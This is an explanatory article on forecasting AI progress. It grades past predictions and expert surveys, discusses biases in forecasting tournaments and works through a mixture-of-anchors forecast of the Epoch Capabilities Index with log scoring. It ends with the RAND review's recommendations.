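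One surprising result may be chance, so a forecaster needs several to tell whether the pace of progress has changed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the writer says that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations, but he did not change his mind much because some models are bound to be large jumps. He changed it more after Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations he had already raised and he had seen AI systems complete programming tasks that would take people months or years, including some whose solutions were not on the internet.

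### Predictions that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In mid-2026, the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, compared it with events and estimated that actual progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive about three to ten months late.

That is a good result for such a dramatic scenario, though the writers were grading their own work, and the percentage depends on which measures they include. In the latest grading they dropped older predictions about benchmark scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. They acknowledge some clear misses, including the prediction that China would merge its leading AI projects into one by mid-2026, which has not happened. Their largest numerical error was overestimating public concern, as respondents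 to the 2025 survey also did. The slower pace is an average, so some parts of the scenario may be running proportionally later than others, and Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI found a far larger gap.

After overestimating progress in 2025, the same group underestimated it at the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that over the previous three to five months, AI agents had improved at programming faster than the group had expected. Two of its members lowered their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

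Individual public predictions have often been much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* grades some of them. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the grader marked as mostly false. Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. These are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Statements like these predictions attract attention because they are bold, so they are a poor sample of what informed people expected. But a forecaster who reads only about underestimates on MATH and MMLU could easily come to believe, wrongly, that the boldest prediction is always the safest.

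### Have forecasters learned?

Sarma and colleagues conclude from Steinhardt's experiment that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters still predicted too little progress. The evidence for improvement is weak. In the first year, Steinhardt had no formal forecasts from researchers and relied on his impressions from conversations. In the second year, he used the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who gave numerical forecasts with a little money at stake. Steinhardt suggests that greater effort and self-selection explain part of the difference. These experts' forecasts were also for 2024, so in 2023 he could only compare them with newer forecasts from Metaculus.

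Two surveys by the researcher Katja Grace cover a longer period. In 2016 she asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay, and she repeated the questions in 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presents the first survey, noted that the experts expected AI to reach many of the milestones within ten years, so their reliability could be checked against what happened.

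In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 expert surveys in 2023. He compared when milestones arrived with the experts' median dates. For the 2016 survey, he counted six milestones as early and six as late, so those experts showed no bias. For the 2022 survey, he counted nine as early and none as late. This contrast exaggerates how much the forecasts worsened, because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have counted as late by 2023.

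Other details are better evidence that the 2022 experts were wrong. The experts had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. AI had already reached some of them when the experts answered. In 2019 a program beat leading poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, but in 2022 the median expert expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and met five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years.

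Alexander suspects that many experts choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give about the same number whenever someone asks. If they always did this, their dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas keeping their original dates would have meant no change. The median milestone moved three years later. This habit did little harm in 2016, when many milestones were several years away, but a lot of harm in 2022. The wording of a question also affected the answers greatly. In 2016 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation instead.

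Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the two surveys don't show the same people getting worse. None of the other exercises followed a fixed group either, so the smaller errors in the 2025 survey may reflect who took part. They may also reflect the benchmarks used. By the end of 2024, forecasters knew from several years of examples that scores could jump. But forecasters who learn from past errors can still forecast too low if the pace rises again, as it did for revenue in 2025 and for time horizons in early 2026.

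LEAP could eventually answer the question because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast from the previous summer of how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Both averages moved in the direction of recent surprises, but nobody can check the forecasts before 2040.

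### Who takes part and what they are asked

The AI Digest found most of its respondents through X and its newsletter, so they were not typical of experts or of the public. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Even this group, which might be expected to overestimate progress, underestimated revenue, and a more typical group would probably have been further off. Their good record on benchmarks doesn't show that other forecasters would have done as well.

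Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence about whose long-range views to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

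Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament were too cautious about benchmarks and too bold about papers and supercomputers, so the choice of questions can determine which error appears in a tournament's results. Benchmarks are also not a random sample of what AI might do. Researchers tend to build and promote tests on which they expect progress to be possible and interesting, and people write fewer questions about abilities that nobody is working on.

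Scoring forecasts early also overrepresents events that happened sooner than expected. When a question asks for the date of an event, a surprisingly early event can be scored years before a late one. The gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad could count against the forecasters in 2025, but many of the events they expected too soon could not yet be counted. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. Questions about a score on a fixed date, like Steinhardt's, avoid this bias because they resolve on the same day whether progress is fast or slow.

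The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated their survey for 2026, again asking about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The new forecasts can't be fully scored until the year ends. A comparison with the 2025 results would be most informative if the organisers reported separately on people who answered both surveys and gave all respondents up-to-date starting values.

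## Building a forecast from several anchors

A forecaster who can't tell whether progress will stop, follow its long-run trend or keep up its recent pace can divide the probability among the three. Each possibility supplies an anchor, a number to start from. The example below applies this method to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale for models. It starts on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and forecasts the best score on 3 September 2026.

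### Three anchors

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 had the highest score in August 2025, so the no-change forecast is 150. A trend forecast takes the slope from an earlier record-holder to GPT-5 and extends it for 392 days, or 1.07 years.

| Anchor | Earlier record-holder | Slope per year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 0 | 150 |
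| Longer window | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | 9.9 points | 161 |
| Shorter window | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (127.6) | 16.9 points | 168 |

Each slope depends on only two models. A line fitted to all the record-holders gives 161 again for the longer window and 170 for the shorter one.

The two windows differ because only the longer one includes the slow year between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, when the best score rose by just 1.4 points in 392 days. This forecast also covers 392 days.

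The example involves some hindsight. It uses only models released by 7 August 2025, but their scores come from a September 2026 table, and Epoch AI did not publish its finding of a break in April 2024 until late 2025. A forecaster in August 2025 still had other reasons to expect a faster pace. Epoch AI notes that Kwa and colleagues had already identified a possible speed-up in time horizons in 2024. The first reasoning models had also come out in September 2024, and a line through the six record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 reaches 165. These reasons could have justified a short window, though perhaps not one that began in April 2024.

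### From anchors to probabilities

An anchor is a single number, and the result will almost certainly differ from it. The simplest way to allow for this is to put a bell curve (a normal distribution) around each anchor. The example uses a standard deviation of 4 points, so each curve has 90% of its probability within about 6.6 points of its centre. It then gives no change a weight of 10% and each trend 45%. The weighted sum of the three curves is called a mixture:

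f(x) = 0.10 × f₁₅₀(x) + 0.45 × f₁₆₁(x) + 0.45 × f₁₆₈(x)

Here f₁₅₀(x) is the height at x of the curve centred on 150, and the other curves are labelled the same way. The height is a probability density, meaning probability per point of the scale. The mixture has a median of about 164 and a 90% interval from 150 to 173, with a 71% chance of a score above 160 and a 14% chance of one above 170.

The spread and weights are illustrative, but 10% for no change is defensible. A forecaster who had predicted no change when GPT-4 came out would have missed by only 1.4 points over the same length of time. A bell curve is a poor shape for this anchor because it puts half of the 10% below 150, and the best score can't fall unless Epoch AI re-estimates the scale. A more careful forecaster would move that 5% above 150.

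A mixture keeps the disagreement between the anchors as part of the forecast's uncertainty, which averaging them would lose. The weighted average is 163, and a single curve around 163 with the same spread would put almost no probability near 151 or 175, even though one anchor is close to 151 and another is within 7 points of 175.

### Scoring the forecast

Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra, which came out on the forecast date, put the model at 167. The log score is a common way to judge a probability forecast against a result like this. It is the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the result, and higher is better. For a bell curve with centre m and a standard deviation of 4,

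log score = −2.31 − (x − m)² / 32

The first term is the best possible score for this spread, and the second is the penalty for missing. Forecasters get their highest expected log score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Only differences between scores matter, and a difference of 1 means the higher-scoring forecast gave the result about 2.7 times the density that the other did.

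To score the mixture, the forecaster adds the weighted densities and then takes the logarithm. At 167 the three densities are 0.00001, 0.032 and 0.097, so the mixture's density is 0.058 and its log score is −2.85. The table compares this score with those for three other possible results.

| Result | No change | Longer window | Shorter window | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | −2.34 | −5.43 | −11.34 | −4.45 |
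| 161 | −6.09 | −2.31 | −3.84 | −2.90 |
| **167 (actual)** | −11.34 | −3.43 | −2.34 | −2.85 |
| 175 | −21.84 | −8.43 | −3.84 | −4.62 |

The shorter window scored best. The mixture came second, as it does in every row, while each of the other forecasts does badly in at least one. Each trend has a weight of 45% in the mixture, so the mixture's density is always at least 45% of either trend's, and its log score is at most 0.80 (the size of ln 0.45) below that of the better trend. The no-change curve has a weight of 10%, so the mixture's log score is at most 2.30 below that curve's.

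The mixture is the safer choice before the result is known. Compared with an even split between the two trends, putting some weight on no change lowered the score at 167 by about 0.1, but it would have raised the score from −6.12 to −4.45 if progress had stalled at 151.

### How much one result can settle

The log scores imply that the shorter window put about three times as much probability density on 167 as the longer one did. A forecaster who began with equal weights should therefore now give the shorter window about 75% and the longer one about 25%. A one-in-four chance that the longer window is better is too large to ignore, so the forecast should still include it.

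The factor of three also depends on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the factor would be about 79, and the same result would look almost conclusive. One 13-month forecast is not enough to measure the right spread.

Errors in the scores could also change which window looks more accurate. The two windows would do equally well if Astra had scored 164.5, only 2.5 points below its actual result. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, an earlier record-holder, runs from 159.0 to 164.9, and Astra's score is unlikely to be much more certain.

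Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive. GPT-4 and o1 have moved by less than half a point since an earlier edition, but GPT-5.5 Pro has moved more. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* gives its first score as 159, and by September it was 161.7. If Astra's score fell by as much as GPT-5.5 Pro's rose, the longer window would give a slightly more accurate forecast than the shorter one. Epoch AI has since adopted a different statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

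Such revisions can reverse a forecaster's view of which trend is better along the way. In early February 2026 the best score was 156.2, while the longer window implied 154.9 and the shorter one 158.4. That score was strong evidence against no change but hardly any evidence about which trend was better. By 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out, the longer window implied 157.0 and the shorter one 162.0. With a spread of 3 points for this shorter horizon, the September figure of 161.7 raises the shorter window's weight from 45% to 77%. The first published figure of 159 instead lowers it to 43% and raises the longer window's weight to 57%. A forecaster following the index as it was published could therefore have updated in the wrong direction despite reasoning correctly.

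### A procedure

The same method works for other measures of performance.

1. **Fix the question.** Name the measure, the date and the edition of the index that will decide the result. It also helps to say which stage of progress the question is about. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its use in widely adopted products, and measurable effects on society. An ECI forecast concerns only the first. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, although software can spread much faster.

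2. **Find the latest value.** Check who measured it, when, and with what margin of error. All the anchors start from this number, so an error in it affects them all.

3. **Choose the scale.** A straight line suits the ECI, which has no ceiling. Percentages usually need the logit scale and time horizons a logarithmic one. It is possible to forecast on one scale and convert to another, but the conversion adds error. Epoch AI found that ability on its scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which leaves a good deal unexplained for any single model.

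4. **Compute the no-change anchor and at least two trends.** If the record is long enough, test the trends on it first. In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI repeated such a test each time it added a model to the record, and checked whether dropping a single observation would change which curve came first. If it would, the winner doesn't deserve much more weight than the runner-up.

5. **List reasons for a bend.** Limits on spending, deliberate pauses, new training methods and help from AI in research could all change the slope. For each reason, write down its direction and rough size before changing the weights. Otherwise it is easy to remember only the reasons that favour the forecast one already had.

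6. **Widen the interval with distance.** If records scatter around the line with standard deviation a, and the slope is uncertain by u points a year, the spread after h years is

   √(a² + u²h²)

   With a = 2 and u = 3.2, the spread is 4 points after 13 months, 6.7 after two years and 9.8 after three.

7. **Decide in advance what would change the forecast.** For the ECI example, the forecaster could have promised to recalculate the weights every six months and to drop an anchor whose weight fell below 1%.

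Epoch AI's ECI forecast is also a mixture, as in the sixth step. Epoch AI resamples the scores 500 times, fits a line to the record-setting reasoning models in each sample, and averages the 500 resulting distributions. The 90% interval widens from 6.1 points for August 2025 to 10.1 points for January 2027. For 3 September 2026, based on data from two days earlier, it ran from 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra's score of 167 fell inside it. But all 500 lines start with the first reasoning models in September 2024, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of window.

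The uncertainty becomes very large over longer periods. In late 2025, Epoch AI extended its trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The AI Futures Project gave a useful example of the seventh step in early 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and the group published the reasons. The group defines an automated coder as arriving when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Three of the reasons were METR's new set of tasks, results from new models, and a shorter estimate of the doubling time. The fourth was that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

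Changing the requirement after seeing an impressive model invites the same suspicion as moving the goalposts. But he disclosed the change, so readers who accept the new data but not the new requirement can undo it. Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his doubling time of four months, and they can add those months back.

### When all the anchors are wrong

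The weights in a mixture are a matter of judgement, so a forecaster could choose them to get a preferred answer and then present the result as a calculation. In the example, though, the exact weights matter less than including both trends. The log score is −3.17 with 70% on the longer window and 20% on the shorter one, and −2.60 with those two weights swapped. That difference is much smaller than the penalty for relying on the no-change forecast alone.

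An error shared by every anchor is more serious, because no choice of weights can correct it. A forecaster using this method in April 2024 would have had this problem. GPT-4 Turbo led the index with 127.6, and the slope since GPT-4 was only 1.3 points a year, which gives a forecast of 129 for early May 2025, 392 days later. A longer record would have helped somewhat. Epoch AI later extended the index back to December 2021 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024, although it warns that the earliest scores are very uncertain. That slope gives a forecast of 136. The best score by early May 2025 was 147, from OpenAI's o3.

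With the same spread and weights as before, the mixture would have had a log score of about −6.8. Putting all the weight on the best of the three anchors would have raised it only to −6.0. Testing the trends on recent data could have made the forecast worse, because the flattest anchors had the best record over the previous year. All three anchors extended data from before developers released models that reason at length.

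A forecaster who can't foresee a new method can still avoid treating its effects as almost impossible by reserving some weight for a change that no anchor includes. Suppose the forecaster had given 10% to a very wide curve, centred on 136 with a standard deviation of 12, and reduced the other weights in proportion. The score would have been about −5.7 instead of −6.8, which is still poor. In a year when one of the ordinary anchors turned out to be right, the wide curve would have lowered the score by at most about 0.1.

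Agreement between different forecasting methods is weaker evidence than it seems for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. It does, but the experts, traders and modellers all read about the same new systems. The review also notes that the companies that spend the most often have the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm what they predict.

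### Recommendations from the RAND review

Sarma and colleagues make three recommendations about using forecasts and five about improving them. They advise governments to plan for demanding scenarios. They also caution against treating forecasts as data points to average, and suggest looking at the views of technological change behind them. For example, some experts expect that scaling up present methods will produce AGI by about 2030, while others think it needs new ideas and may come after 2050. Averaging these dates gives 2040, which neither group has given a reason to expect.

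A mixture fits this advice if the forecaster publishes the components as well as the total. A planner can then plan separately for progress stalling and for the recent pace continuing, without accepting the forecaster's weights of 10% and 45%.

The review also recommends conditional questions. It argues that officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance. It would be more useful to forecast the best ECI score in a year's time both with and without a particular limit on training compute. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can ever score the other forecast.

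To improve the forecasts, Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test the influential models as severely as economists and climate scientists test theirs. Testers would challenge the main assumptions, vary the inputs and compare predictions with results. Sarma and colleagues note that no one has systematically and independently replicated either Cotra's Biological Anchors model or Davidson's later one. They also want to involve a wider range of experts, including historians of technology and econometricians, and to sort the experts' disagreements into those about facts, theories and values.

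According to the review, forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is hard in a small field. Google DeepMind paid for the study that set out the method behind the ECI, and two of the study's five authors worked there. Epoch AI published the code, so others can check the calculations, but the calculations still depend on Epoch's choice of benchmarks.

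Sarma and colleagues' remaining recommendations concern data. They call for public money for new tests, including some with questions that change every month and others that testers keep secret. They want monitoring that follows several imperfect indicators at once and can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends. They also ask AI companies to measure in a standard way how much of their research AI does, which outsiders can only guess at. Forecasters would still need judgement to set weights, but they would have more scored results to learn them from. The review lists the lack of such results among the field's main weaknesses.
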